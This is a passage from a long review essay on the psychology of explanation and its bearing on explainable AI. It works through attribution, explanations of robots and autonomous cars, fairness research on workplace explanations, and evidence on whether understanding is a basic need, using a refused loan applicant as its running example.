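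The older division of causes into person and situation does not match these distinctions. "He refused her because she had missed a payment" and "he refused her because he thought she was unreliable" can express the same reason, although the first seems to put the cause outside the officer and the second inside him. Only the second contains a word for a mental state. A researcher who sorts explanations into person and situation will count this difference in wording as a difference in causes, and will also put the officer's caution and his belief about repayment together under "person", although the officer weighed only the belief. Knobe and Malle make this point about a woman who punishes her son. A trait of hers may lie behind her reason, but she was probably not aware of it when she decided. They conclude that the idea of "person attributions" is of no use in studying how actors and observers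 differ. This would fit Malle's later finding that the supposed difference between actors and observers averages about zero.

### Miller's review and artificial intelligence

Miller brought this research to computer scientists, most of whom he thought were unaware of it. After surveying more than 250 publications, he concluded that people look for contrastive explanations and select one or two causes from a very large number, often with some bias. He also concluded that explaining is social, because people fit their explanations to what they think the other person believes.

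He also concluded that "probabilities probably don't matter", by which he meant that a statistical pattern will not satisfy people unless they also hear what causes it. He accepts that an explanation should be likely to be true. This is a problem for the bank, whose rule about missed payments may be based only on a correlation in its records. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that people who miss a payment default more often, but she may reply that this is about other people. To satisfy her, it would have to explain why missing a payment leads to default, and it may not know.

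Miller's recommendations also depend on the assumption that people want the same kind of explanation from machines as from one another. He cites Maartje de Graaf and Malle, who argued in 2017 that because people ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect such agents to explain themselves in human terms.

### Whether people give machines reasons

In 2019 de Graaf and Malle tested part of this argument by analysing how people explained robots' behaviour in their own words. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, cite the results as evidence that people spontaneously explain robots with the same tools they use for humans.

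Later work suggests some limits. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), the human-like explanations that people expected from robots mostly referred to what the robot perceived, wanted or thought, and very few mentioned feelings or choices. Only two explanations named another action the robot could have taken, so if people have a contrast in mind, they seldom state it.

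People can also credit a robot with mental abilities it does not have. Thellman and de Graaf describe an experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a person trying to trick a robot called Pepper by moving a ball from one cup to another while the robot looked away. Nineteen per cent explained the robot's behaviour by saying it believed the person was deceiving it, although robots arguably do not form beliefs about other minds. These participants were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later negotiation, so the explanation people choose may affect how they treat it.

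It is less clear whether people mean such explanations literally. Many researchers follow Dennett in thinking that people can explain what a robot does by its beliefs without supposing that it really has any, as Heider and Simmel's viewers presumably did with triangles. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, replies that, on a plausible reading of "attribute", attributing a belief to a robot means believing that the robot has it. He distinguishes this from using the idea only to predict what the robot will do, as one might accept a premise for the sake of argument. Researchers cannot tell just from what people say which of the two they are doing. Most of these studies also concern robots, which move about and seem to pursue things, so the applicant may not see a program that subtracts 40 points in the same way.

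### Explanations of driving

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, compared several kinds of explanation directly. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. In the first of two studies, 54 Americans each watched seven animations and wrote about the behaviour of a blue car. Half of them read that the car was self-driving. One prompt asked them only to describe what it did. The others asked for three kinds of explanation:

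- **Purpose:** why the car "took these actions over different actions to reach its goal".
- **Mechanism:** how the situation influenced the car to act as it did.
- **Counterfactual:** what changes to the situation would make the car act differently.

In the second study, 382 other people rated the 986 explanations but not the plain descriptions. The researchers measured quality by averaging ratings of how satisfying, complete and detailed each explanation was. Explanations written for the purpose and mechanism prompts both scored slightly higher than those written for the counterfactual prompt, by about the same amount (regression coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10). Comparing the prompts therefore gives no reason to prefer purposes to mechanisms.

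The case for purposes rests more on how the raters saw each explanation. The more an explanation seemed to them to concern the car's goals, desires or intentions, the higher they rated its quality, and this predicted quality ratings better than any other feature they judged. But the same people made both judgments, and someone who likes an explanation may rate it higher on everything. Words that the researchers counted as signs of purpose also appeared unprompted in 38 per cent of the plain descriptions, but the most common was "wait to", which people might use of a car without thinking about its goals.

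Earlier experiments had favoured counterfactual explanations. Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne showed people the decisions of a program that judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. People were more satisfied when they read that the person would have been under the limit after 3 units of alcohol than when they read that 5 units had put the person over it. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people treat a self-driving car as an agent, but don't see a program that applies a simple rule that way. If they are right, the applicant may be happy with a counterfactual explanation, because her bank's scoring system is much more like the alcohol program than the car.

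The wording of the prompts may also explain the result. The counterfactual prompt was not quite a question about why the car acted as it did, and it discouraged any mention of purpose. It called for statements like "if the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped", which leaves the purpose out. "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians" is also counterfactual, but it makes the purpose clear. The purpose prompt was itself contrastive, because it was about why the car did one thing "over" another. So the study doesn't count against Hilton's and Miller's claim that people want contrastive explanations.

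Gyevnar and colleagues also found that raters judged the explanations to be of similar quality, and saw a similar amount of purpose in them, whether the writer had been explaining a self-driving car or an ordinary one. This suggests that people write much the same explanations for both. It can't show that people judge explanations of humans and machines by the same standard, because the rating questions always called the car self-driving.

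### What a selected explanation leaves out

An explanation that names one cause leaves out others. People tend to fill the gaps themselves, and Jacovi and colleagues warn that they may do so wrongly. Wong and colleagues cite experiments by Lara Kirfel and others in which listeners learned more from a causal explanation than it stated. If the bank tells the applicant that her missed payment made the difference, she may infer that her change of job did not count. Suppose the bank stops deducting points for a new job after a year. She would then have 610 points in four months and could get the loan. But if she thinks only the missed payment matters, she may wait years for it to disappear from her record.

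A contrast also leaves out whatever the two cases have in common. The bank applied the same rule to the neighbour, so the rule cannot explain why it treated the two of them differently. The rule would be part of the answer only if the applicant asked why another bank, with a limit of 570 points, would have lent to her. A bank that would rather not discuss its rule can keep comparing her with other applicants without saying anything false. This is tempting because, as Thellman and de Graaf point out, people also use explanations to influence what others think of them.

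Every explanation leaves out some of an event's causes, because nobody can list them all. Jacovi and colleagues propose two ways to reduce the harm this can do, the first of which is to tell a fuller causal story. In their example, dirt on a self-driving car's camera leads the software to read a 20 km/h sign as 50, and the car crashes after hitting a bump at that speed. People who hear only that the car was speeding may conclude that it ignores speed limits. They need to know what happened in the world, how the software represented it, and what else contributed to the crash. Jacovi and colleagues compared a wide variety of existing methods for explaining AI with this standard and judged that each left out at least one of these parts.

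Their second proposal is to let people ask about further contrasts, such as whether the car would have crashed with a clean camera. They count an explanation as successful if it gives a person a picture of the system that further observations do not contradict. This standard suits someone who sees the system every day and can notice when the picture is wrong. But the applicant sees only one refusal, and she may never see a case that contradicts her mistaken belief about her job. She is also unlikely to ask about a deduction she does not know about. The bank would do better to name both deductions from the start, and then say which one answers her question.

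## The view that people want reasons because they want fair treatment

Even if the bank names both deductions, the refused applicant may wonder whether it applies the same rule to everyone, and whether anybody would listen if she disputed the missed payment. She would then be asking how the bank treated her, not how it arrived at 580 points. Several psychologists think people want reasons largely to judge how they were treated. A reason lets them check whether those in charge behaved properly, and the effort of giving one shows some respect. All the evidence concerns decisions that people made, such as court rulings and pay cuts, so it can't show whether anyone expects the same of a machine.

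### From a say in the decision to an honest account of it

The idea grew out of research on procedural justice, or how fair a decision process seems. In a 1975 book on legal disputes, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, which is the chance to choose and present the evidence. They found that, regardless of who won, people thought a trial fairer if the two sides presented their own cases than if the judge ran the inquiry. They explained this by arguing that people who have to leave the decision to a judge can still influence it through what they present in court.

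In 1988 Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed another reason why people value a hearing. People care about their standing in the groups they belong to, and they judge it partly by how the group's authorities treat them. A judge who hears people out shows them that they matter. This explanation and the one based on influence make different predictions about a hearing that comes too late to change the decision. In 1990 Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, others only afterwards, and others not at all. Students thought the procedure was fairest when they could comment early, but they also thought it was fairer to be heard late than not at all. Influence evidently matters, but it can't be the only reason people value a hearing.

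In 1986 Robert Bies and Joseph Moag argued that people judge how decision-makers communicate separately from the procedure they follow. A company's hiring procedure may be excellent, for example, even if its recruiter lies to candidates. People look for honesty and respect, and for a justification when the news is bad. Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005) point out in *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?* that employees often know little about how their managers reach decisions, so the managers' explanation may be all they have to judge by. A bank's customers usually know even less about how the bank reaches its decisions.

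Later researchers divided this kind of fairness into interpersonal justice, which is about politeness and respect, and informational justice, which is about explanations. Jason Colquitt's 2001 questionnaire measures informational justice with five questions about whether the person in charge was candid, explained the procedures thoroughly, explained them reasonably, gave details in good time, and adapted what they said to the individual's needs. None tests whether the respondent knows how the decision was made. The applicant could give a frank and patient clerk the highest score on all five and still be unable to name the two deductions. Informational justice is therefore closer to the sense of understanding than to understanding itself.

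### Pay cuts and missing stock

The best-known study took place in three factories in the American Midwest owned by one company. After losing two large contracts, the company cut pay by 15 per cent for ten weeks at two of the factories to avoid layoffs. For *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, Greenberg (1990) arranged for the workers at these two factories to hear very different announcements, assigned at random.

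At plant A, the company's president met with the workers for about 90 minutes. He showed charts of the company's cash flow, told them that everyone at the plant would take the same cut, and said several times how sorry he was. He spent about an hour answering their questions. At plant B, a vice president met with the workers for 15 minutes. He told them that the company had lost the contracts and that the cut would last ten weeks, and he offered to answer one or two questions before he left to catch a plane. Workers at plant C kept their normal pay.

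Every week, headquarters staff who did not know the hypothesis calculated the percentage of tools and supplies that had gone missing without a known cause. The workers also rated how fair their pay was.

| Plant | Missing stock during the cut | Resignations during the cut | Fairness of pay before the cut (20 to 90) | Fairness of pay during the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cut with a full explanation | 5.7% | 1 | 61.2 | 59.6 |
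| B: cut with a brief explanation | 8.9% | 12 | 56.9 | 40.2 |
| C: no cut | 3.7% | 0 | 61.3 | 61.0 |

During the cut, the rate of missing stock was 5.2 percentage points higher at plant B than at plant C, but only 2 points higher at plant A. If these figures measure theft, the extra theft was about 60 per cent lower at plant A, which got the full explanation, than at plant B. The three plants did not differ significantly before the cut or after it ended.

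Workers at both plants knew the cause of the cut and when it would end. If they had wanted an explanation only to predict their pay, the brief one should have been nearly enough. Plant A's workers also received evidence that the cause was real, an assurance that management had considered the alternatives, and an apology. On its face, the study is therefore good evidence for the fair-treatment view.

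But Greenberg changed all these things together and, as he acknowledges, can't tell which of them mattered. Perhaps workers just take a president more seriously than a vice president. The study also had only one factory in each condition. Greenberg treated the weekly figures as separate observations, but ten weeks of figures from one factory are weaker evidence than figures from ten factories. He accepts that the factories may have differed beforehand, for example in how much workers tolerated stealing. He also couldn't trace the missing stock to individuals, so we don't know whether the people who felt most underpaid took it. Across the sample, workers' ratings of how well their employer had explained their pay were almost unrelated to their ratings of how fair that pay was (a correlation of 0.07). We would expect a stronger correlation if the explanation made the cut seem fair, although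 the figure may be low partly because many ratings came from workers on normal pay.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Stealing in the Name of Justice*, Greenberg (1993) underpaid students for a task and separately varied how much information they received about their pay and how considerately the experimenter treated them. According to Bobocel and Zdaniuk, his later studies found that thorough information and a considerate manner each improved people's reactions, and that an explanation with both worked best. By contrast, *Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey of staff at 18 fast-food restaurants, found that the perceived fairness of procedures helped to predict how much theft employees had seen, but the fairness of their personal treatment did not. The survey can't show what causes theft, and people may not report all the theft they see.

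### Excuses and justifications

Researchers who study workplace explanations distinguish excuses from justifications. Someone who gives an excuse admits that the outcome was bad but denies responsibility for it. For example, a bank that refuses a loan might say that a new regulation forbids it to lend to anyone with a credit score below 600. Someone who gives a justification accepts responsibility but argues that the outcome was right, or less bad than it seems. The bank might instead say that its minimum score protects people from debts they can't repay.

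*To justify or excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003) combined the results of 54 independent samples. The studies dated from 1986 to 2001, according to the trade publication PLANSPONSOR. The researchers examined whether people received an explanation and how adequate it was. They found strong effects on how fair people thought a decision was and on how they responded to it. People who received explanations, or better ones, cooperated more, retaliated less and were less inclined to leave.

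Findings on whether an explanation was adequate need more caution than findings on whether people received one. In workplace surveys, the same employees usually rate both the explanation and the fairness of the decision, so a good opinion of one may raise their rating of the other, as with the ratings of driving explanations.

Excuses had stronger effects than justifications. Shaw and colleagues had predicted this from a theory that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what might have happened. The applicant can't blame the bank for choosing badly if it had no choice, but if it justifies its limit, she may still think it should have chosen a lower one. She therefore wants to know what the bank could have done differently, whereas an ordinary counterfactual explanation tells her what she could have done differently.

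The advantage of excuses depends on whether people believe them, and perhaps on when they hear them. In 1996 Donald Conlon and Noel Murray studied how companies answered customers' letters of complaint, and found that customers reacted better to apologies and justifications than to excuses. They suggested that people who write to complain have already decided who is to blame. If so, an excuse might work in the bank's first letter but annoy the applicant if it comes in reply to her appeal. Excuses can also damage the reputation of whoever gives them. In a study by Ramona Bobocel and others, people imagined that their manager had refused a request. They thought the manager was friendlier, but a weaker leader, if the manager blamed someone else.

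Job candidates resemble the loan applicant more closely than employees do, because many candidates deal with the organisation only once. *Effects of explanations on applicant reactions* (Truxillo, Bodner and colleagues, 2009) pooled the research on job candidates and found that explanations made selection seem fairer. However, Bobocel and Zdaniuk cite a 1999 study in which personal details strengthened both the good and the bad effects of an explanation. A detailed letter might convince the loan applicant that the bank was fair but also make her think worse of herself.

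These studies show that people often react well to explanations, but not why they ask for them. To test whether the motive is a desire for fair treatment, researchers would have to see whether people ask for fewer reasons once they know the decision was fair, or whether they would rather learn how the authority behaved than what caused the decision.

### Fair treatment under uncertainty

Van den Bos and Lind (2002) developed uncertainty management theory in *Uncertainty management by means of fairness judgments* to explain why people care so much about fair treatment. It is based on the idea that people generally dislike feeling uncertain about the world and their place in it. Fair treatment can make things seem more certain or make the uncertainty easier to bear. The theory's main claim is that fairness may therefore matter most when people are unsure of themselves, and that they should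 then react more strongly to both fair and unfair treatment.

Van den Bos, in *Trust in Social Institutions*, distinguishes this personal uncertainty from informational uncertainty, which is having too little information to make a confident judgment. The applicant may have both. She doesn't know whether she can trust the bank, and finding out would take years of dealing with it. But after one or two conversations, she can form an impression of how fairly its staff treat her. Van den Bos argues that people use such impressions in place of the information they lack. If the clerk listens to her and checks her record, she will be more inclined to trust the bank.

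An early test, *Uncertainty management* (van den Bos, 2001), asked some participants to write about how it feels to be uncertain. Participants then either had or did not have a chance to say how many lottery tickets they should receive compared with another participant. Whether they had a say made more difference to their feelings if they had written about uncertainty. In *An enquiry concerning the principles of cultural norms and values* (van den Bos, Poortvliet and colleagues, 2005), thinking about uncertainty consistently had a bigger effect than thinking about another disturbing subject, one's own death.

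A later paper, *Real personal uncertainty induced by means of task-related feedback* (2011), tried to make people feel uncertain rather than have them write about uncertainty. In its first experiment, 145 students at Utrecht University did a ten-minute reaction test that other people supposedly found easy. The computer told some students they were among the worst 7 per cent and the rest that they were among the best 7 per cent. It then either asked for their opinion about a second test or told them the experimenter was not interested in their opinion.

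Students who had a say rated the fairness of their treatment at 5.25 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.77 for those who did not. The gap was wider among students who believed they had done badly, mainly because they were more critical of being refused a say. The theory predicts this wider gap, but the effect of uncertainty was small compared with the effect of having a say.

These students may also not have been very uncertain. Those with bad results rated their uncertainty at 2.94 out of 7, and those with good results at 2.35, both below the midpoint. A student who learns that 93 per cent of people did better has quite definite information about how she did. She may have minded the refusal more because her pride was hurt.

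Participants in these experiments felt better treated when they had a chance to speak, even though they received no explanation. If the theory is right, a respectful conversation could leave the applicant less troubled even if it ruled out none of her four possible explanations for the refusal. She would still lack the definite answer that a person with a strong need for cognitive closure wants. Van den Bos and colleagues describe a "fundamental need" to feel certain about one's world. Even if everyone has that need, it is not a need for explanations, since other kinds of fair treatment may meet it.

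### Whether explanations pacify people who were wronged

If considerate treatment can calm people without informing them, it can also calm people who have good reason to complain. Plant A's workers lost the same 15 per cent of their pay as plant B's, yet they thought their pay almost as fair as before. Greenberg presented this as good for both sides and recommended explanation to employers as an "inexpensive tactic" against theft. He had helped the speakers at both plants prepare their remarks, including carefully worded sentences for their notes.

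He added that workers have to see an explanation as honest and not manipulative, but a skilful liar can meet that condition. There is no sign that the company lied about its finances. If it had, and the workers had believed it, the study would presumably have produced the same figures, because fairness ratings and theft rates show only whether an explanation persuaded people.

The applicant risks accepting a refusal she could have overturned. Suppose she made the payment on time and the bank recorded it wrongly. A clerk who sympathises with her about "the missed payment" may send her home content. Even a rather cold letter would let her find the mistake if it gave the date of the payment, because she could compare it with her own records.

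Bobocel and Zdaniuk note that researchers warned managers from the beginning not to assume that any explanation would do, or that they could use one to cover up a deception. Several experiments support the first part of the warning. In 1996 Bobocel and Farrell found that observers thought a workplace diversity policy less fair if they read an inadequate excuse for it than if they read no explanation. Daniel Skarlicki, Robert Folger and a colleague reported in 2004 that when people received a bad outcome with a polite message or an apology, but no substance, they thought it less fair and were more likely to suspect manipulation than people who received no message.

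People's past experience can also make them harder to pacify. In a 1998 study by Martin Davidson and Raymond Friedman, an excuse did not reduce the sense of injustice among Black participants who read about a Black person being mistreated. Davidson and Friedman thought the participants' own experience of injustice helped them identify with the victim.

The 2004 finding that a polite message without content did worse than silence counts against the view that people want only respect from an explanation. It also suggests that the bank might do better to send a bare refusal than to thank the applicant warmly and mention her "overall credit profile". But the explanations that backfired in these experiments were visibly weak, and a false explanation need not look weak. If the bank sent her a courteous letter with exact but invented figures, she would have little reason to think it unfair.

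## Whether the need for understanding is basic or depends on the situation

All five views can explain why the refused applicant asks the bank for its reasons. But people want many things they do not need, and papers on automated decisions often make the stronger claim that understanding is a basic need. Psychologists who study motivation have set standards for what counts as a basic need.

### Nine criteria for a basic need

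Baumeister and Leary (1995) argue in *The Need to Belong* that people have a basic need for lasting relationships with others who care about them. Before reviewing the evidence, they list nine criteria that any basic need should meet.

| A basic need should | For explanations, this would mean that |
|---|---|
| Have effects in all but adverse conditions | People look for explanations unless something stops them |
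| Affect emotions | Finding an explanation feels good, or lacking one feels bad |
| Direct thinking | Unexplained events hold people's attention |
| Cause harm when unmet, beyond passing distress | People who go without explanations become ill or cope badly |
| Lead people to pursue it until they have enough | People stop asking once they have an explanation, and one explanation can take the place of another |
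| Exist in everyone | People in every culture want explanations |
| Not derive from another motive | People want explanations even when they have nothing else to gain |
| Affect many kinds of behaviour | The desire influences much of what people do |
| Matter beyond psychology | The desire helps to account for patterns in history, economics or society |

A need differs from a want in that leaving it unmet should lead to medical, psychological or behavioural problems, rather than just temporary disappointment. Baumeister and Leary accept that their theory would be false if many people lived happy, healthy lives in isolation.

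The desire for explanations meets some of these criteria easily. An open question can hold people's attention, and answering it can feel good. Science and religion both offer explanations of the world, so the desire may well help explain parts of history too.

It is less clear that one explanation can take the place of another. Baumeister and Leary expect a new friend to make up for a lost one in the long run, as rice satisfies hunger about as well as bread. But learning why ice cubes crackle would presumably not make the applicant less keen to know why the bank refused her. The desire to understand therefore looks more like a series of separate wants than a single need.

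### Children's "why" questions

The usual evidence that everyone wants explanations comes from young children. Michelle Chouinard's *Children's questions* (2007) drew on recordings of four English-speaking children at home, mostly talking to their mothers. From about the age of three, nearly a quarter of their questions asked for an explanation rather than just a fact. According to ASCD's *What children learn from questioning*, an article for teachers, the four asked for explanations about 25 times an hour.

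Young children seem to ask "why?" because they want an explanation, not only to keep an adult talking. In 2009 Brandy Frazier, Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman studied how children responded to adults' answers. In recordings of six children, they found more than 3,100 "how" and "why" questions, Live Science reported. The children were more than twice as likely to repeat a question if the reply did not explain anything. The researchers then showed 42 children aged three to five some puzzling things, such as a story about a boy who pours orange juice on his cereal. When a child asked why, the adult either explained that the boy thought the jug held milk or said that she liked milk on her own cereal. The children were more satisfied with explanations, and kept asking when they did not get one.

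*Young Children Prefer and Remember Satisfying Explanations* (Frazier, Gelman and Wellman, 2016) reports a later experiment with 69 four- and five-year-olds, which again found that children were dissatisfied with replies that explained nothing. These results are good evidence that children want explanations and stop asking when they get them, but not that all children do.

Gauvain, Munroe and Beebe (2013), in *Children's Questions in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, looked for the same behaviour outside the West. They used records from 1978 and 1979 of 96 children, aged three or five, in communities in Belize, Kenya, Nepal and American Samoa. Observers visited each child 30 to 35 times over about six weeks, and on each visit wrote down the first thing the child said or did to someone else. This produced 2,705 utterances.

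Questions that asked for information made up 10 per cent of these utterances, compared with 13.3 per cent for Chouinard's four children, and the difference was not statistically significant. But only 12 of the 269 questions (4.5 per cent) asked for an explanation, compared with 24.3 per cent for Chouinard's children. Those 12 questions came from ten children, none of them from the Kenyan community.

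About 73 of the 269 questions were to a parent, and only two of those asked for an explanation, an even lower share than for questions to other people. So the gap can't be accounted for by the fact that most of the 96 children spent their days with other children, who may be poor sources of explanations.

The children Chouinard studied may be the unusual ones. Gauvain and colleagues mention two studies, from 1933 and 1976, in which only about 8 and 7 per cent of young children's questions were requests for explanations. Both included children under three, who ask "why?" less often, but the figures are still much closer to 4.5 per cent than to Chouinard's 24.3. Two commentators on Chouinard's work suggested that such persistent questioning is typical of middle- and upper-class families in rich countries.

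Gauvain and colleagues do not conclude that the other children were less curious. Most mothers in the four communities said children should be obedient and respectful, and a child who asked an adult "why?" might have seemed insolent. The children could also see for themselves how their households worked. One three-year-old in Nepal asked three of the 12 questions. He spent his days in his father's shop and may have picked up the habit from hearing customers ask questions all the time.

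The need for understanding has therefore not been proven universal. Children in all four communities wanted information, which fits the claim in Jirout, Evans and Son's *Curiosity in children across ages and contexts* that curiosity is universal in childhood. But the evidence that all children want to know why, and not just what or where, comes mainly from children whose parents encourage them to ask.

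### Broken machines, parrots and three-year-olds

Researchers can avoid the problem of manners by watching what children do instead of what they ask. Eleven-month-old babies who see an object seem to float are more likely to drop it, as if to test whether it will fall. They can't yet ask questions, so they have not learned to do this from conversations about causes.

*Epistemic Curiosity in Kea Parrots and Human Children* (Smith, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) compared three-year-olds in California with kea, a New Zealand parrot known for playing with and exploring objects. Each bird or child learned to push a stick into a box, which moved an arm and released a reward, either a piece of peanut for the birds or a sticker for the children. In some trials, the researchers secretly disconnected the arm, so that pushing the stick did nothing, and then delivered the reward by hand. The bird or child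 had 30 seconds to look into the side of the box. Because the reward came either way, they could gain only information by looking.

| | Kea | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 17 | 31 |
| Trials each | 16 | 8 |
| Looked inside at least once | 15 (88%) | 15 (48%) |
| Effect of the broken box on whether they looked | None (p = 0.94) | More looking, but not statistically significant (p = 0.084) |

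Smith and colleagues conclude that the children, but not the kea, were curious about why the box had failed. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The preregistered main analysis did not reach significance. The children did look significantly more at the broken box when the researchers counted looks, or included only the time when the experimenter was out of the room, but these analyses were exploratory. The researchers also analysed the two species separately, so they did not test whether the broken box affected children more than kea. Every child had four trials with the working box before four with the broken one, so something else that changed during the session could have contributed to the difference.

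If the result is real, it supports the idea that children want explanations for their own sake. It is weaker support for the idea that the desire appears in nearly all conditions, because more than half the children never looked inside, even though the toy had just stopped working and they had time and nothing to lose by looking.

Only two children asked "why?", three times in all, and always after the box had failed. Even in California, children may be curious about a cause without asking about it, so counts of "why" questions probably miss much of children's curiosity elsewhere too.

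### When people do without explanations

Children come across far more unexplained things than they could look into, as Liquin and Lombrozo (2020) point out in *Explanation-seeking curiosity in childhood*. Adults do too, and most use a microwave oven for years without wondering why the bowl gets hotter than the food.

In 1981 Paul Wong and Bernard Weiner investigated when people look for causes without being told to. In five experiments, using both imagined and real events, people wrote down the questions that came to mind after an outcome. They were most likely to ask about its cause when it was both bad and unexpected. A loan applicant who is approved as she expected probably won't ask why, even if a program made the decision. That would suggest that people's need to understand decisions about them depends on the situation.

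We could reply that people often don't notice a need once it is met. People who have just eaten aren't hungry, and perhaps people don't ask about ordinary events because they already have a good enough explanation. This may be true of the approved loan, since the applicant can assume that she met the bank's conditions. But most people can't explain how a microwave works, and they don't mind.

Baumeister and Leary say that a motive can't be basic if it has an effect only in highly specific circumstances. Setbacks and surprises are common, so a need to explain them could still count as basic, but a need to understand every decision would not.

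People also accept some things as mysteries. In *Science demands explanation, religion tolerates mystery*, Liquin, Metz and Lombrozo compared scientific questions, such as why the centre of the Earth is so hot, with religious ones, such as why God created the world. Participants thought the scientific questions needed an explanation more than the religious ones did, and they were less willing to accept "it's a mystery" as an answer to them. This was true of both religious believers and non-believers.

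People demanded less explanation for religious claims than for scientific ones even when a second study took into account how sure they were that the claims were true. A third study matched confidence for each person. In that study, the difference was related to whether people thought humans could understand the explanation, whether the same explanation was true for everyone, and whether anyone ought to look for it. *Varieties of Ignorance*, a study of 2,524 mostly Christian Americans, found a similar difference in how people talk. They tended to say that a scientific answer was unknown to them, but that a religious answer was a mystery.

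So the demand for an explanation depends partly on what people believe they can and should find out. This doesn't show that believers can do without explanations, since someone who accepts that God's reasons are a mystery may already use God to explain why the world exists. Liquin and colleagues also cite a study of adults and children aged eight or nine. Participants were more willing to agree that there was "no way to explain" a dog waking up after a vet had declared it dead than a dog waking up from a nap, but few agreed even about the dog declared dead.

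The applicant is unlikely to treat her refusal as a mystery, because she assumes that someone at the bank could find out the reason.

### Whether going without does harm

People sometimes choose not to know. In a 2017 review of information avoidance, Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein discuss people at risk of Huntington's disease who decline a genetic test, and investors who check their savings less often when markets fall. These people are avoiding bad news rather than explanations, so the examples count only indirectly against a need to know why. Avoiding something also doesn't prove that a person doesn't need it, since people who skip meals to lose weight still need food.

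*The pleasures of uncertainty* (2005), by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, describes an experiment that is more directly about explanations. A stranger gave people in a library a card with a dollar coin attached and walked away. Some cards had the added headings "Who are we?" and "Why do we do this?", which made the gift seem easier to explain but added almost no information. A few minutes later, people with these cards were in a less positive mood than people with the plainer ones. Yet when the researchers asked other people which card they would prefer, most chose the one with the headings.

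Wilson proposes that people try to make sense of events, and that events affect them less once they have done so. If he is right, the need for understanding may be more a drive to explain, which doesn't always make people happier, than a requirement for well-being. But going without an explanation for a free dollar is a very small hardship, and people might react differently to an unexplained loss.

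The factory workers in Greenberg's study had lost pay, and more of them resigned when their company explained the loss only briefly. But even those workers knew why their pay had fallen, so the study can't show that lacking an explanation harmed them.

The children in Gauvain and colleagues' study seldom asked "why?", but their other questions showed that they could remember events, plan ahead and think about other people's points of view. Gauvain and colleagues therefore reject the idea that "why" questions are essential to mental development. This is some evidence that children don't need to ask for explanations, but little evidence about whether they need to have them, because they could learn a lot by watching and helping adults.

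American children often go without an explanation as well. In the recordings that Frazier and her colleagues studied, adults gave one only about 37 per cent of the time. The children seem to have coped, but they could ask again or ask someone else.

None of these studies followed people who went without an explanation for something important over a long period and measured their health. They therefore provide no evidence for or against the most important criterion for calling understanding a need, which is whether people's health suffers without it.

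### Whether people want explanations for the sake of something else

Baumeister and Leary suspect that the need for power may serve the need to belong. Similarly, people might want explanations only because they want control, knowledge, closure or fair treatment. But a need can be useful and still be basic. Baumeister and Leary count the need to belong as basic, even though they think it evolved because groups helped people survive and raise children. The test is whether people still want explanations when they can gain nothing else from them, or already have those other benefits by other means.

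The desire for control can explain much of what Wong and Weiner found. People asked most about bad surprises, which they would want to prevent, and they often asked whether they could control the cause. But the desire for control doesn't explain well why people wonder about crackling ice cubes. It also doesn't easily explain why children looked into a box when they already had the sticker, unless they were learning something they might use later.

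The need for understanding may come from a broader desire to learn. Liquin and Lombrozo found in *Determinants and Consequences of the Need for Explanation* that people think a fact demands an explanation more strongly when they expect to learn something new or useful from the answer. The two desires are hard to separate, since understanding is one of the things people learn. Gauvain and colleagues' results suggest that the desire to learn may be the more basic one. As a group, the children in the four communities asked for information about as often as Chouinard's children, but they asked for explanations much less.

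The desire for closure can explain why a child repeats a question after an adult replies by talking about their own cereal, since the question is still unanswered. It less easily explains why people start to wonder about something that wasn't bothering them. This desire also varies in strength between people and situations, so even if it lies behind every request for an explanation, we would have little reason to expect everyone to make the same request.

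Fairness matters only when someone may have been treated badly. It can't be why people ask about ice cubes or tides, but it may be the main reason the applicant asks about her loan. If she lost interest in the two deductions once the bank convinced her that it had treated her fairly, she would have wanted the explanation only as a way to find out whether it had.

None of these motives covers every case alone, but together they easily could. This is compatible with calling understanding a core motive. The social psychologist Susan Fiske lists understanding among five core social motives, along with belonging, control, thinking well of oneself and trust. In her account, belonging underlies the other four, which help people to get on in groups. On that reading, the need for understanding is important and widespread but still derives from another need.

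### What would settle the question

Researchers would need to record children in many more societies, using a single method, to test whether the need for understanding is universal. Gauvain and colleagues note that their four communities lived mainly by farming, and that hunter-gatherers and people in large cities might differ. Including the broken box would also help, because a child who has learned not to question adults can still look inside when the adults have left. If children everywhere looked more often after a failure, differences in how often they ask "why?" would matter much less.

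Testing whether a lack of understanding harms people is more difficult, because researchers can't ethically withhold explanations from them for years. But they could study people who already lack an explanation, such as patients whose symptoms no doctor can explain or visa applicants who were refused without being given a reason. They would have to compare these people with others who had the same symptoms or the same refusal but know why, because the illness or the refusal could itself cause harm.

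A bank could help test whether the desire to understand is a means to something else. It could send every refused applicant a letter that said when to apply again and what to change, and offered an independent check that the bank had followed its rules. Half of the letters, chosen at random, would also give the reasons for the refusal. The other applicants would have a good deal of control and some assurance of fairness, but no explanation. If they asked for one just as often as applicants who had received an ordinary refusal, that would suggest that people want understanding for its own sake. If they also slept worse or worried more months later than those who had been told why, that would be some evidence of a need.

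## Whether explanations satisfy because they inform or because they feel complete

The refused applicant could be satisfied with the bank's letter because she learned from it why she fell short, or only because it seemed to settle the matter. Explanatory satisfaction is the feeling that an explanation has answered the question. If people seek explanations in order to learn, they should feel more satisfied the more they have learned. If they mainly want to end their uncertainty, any answer that seems adequate should satisfy them, and an applicant who quickly accepts a vague letter could be as satisfied as one who can name both deductions.

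### Satisfaction and test scores

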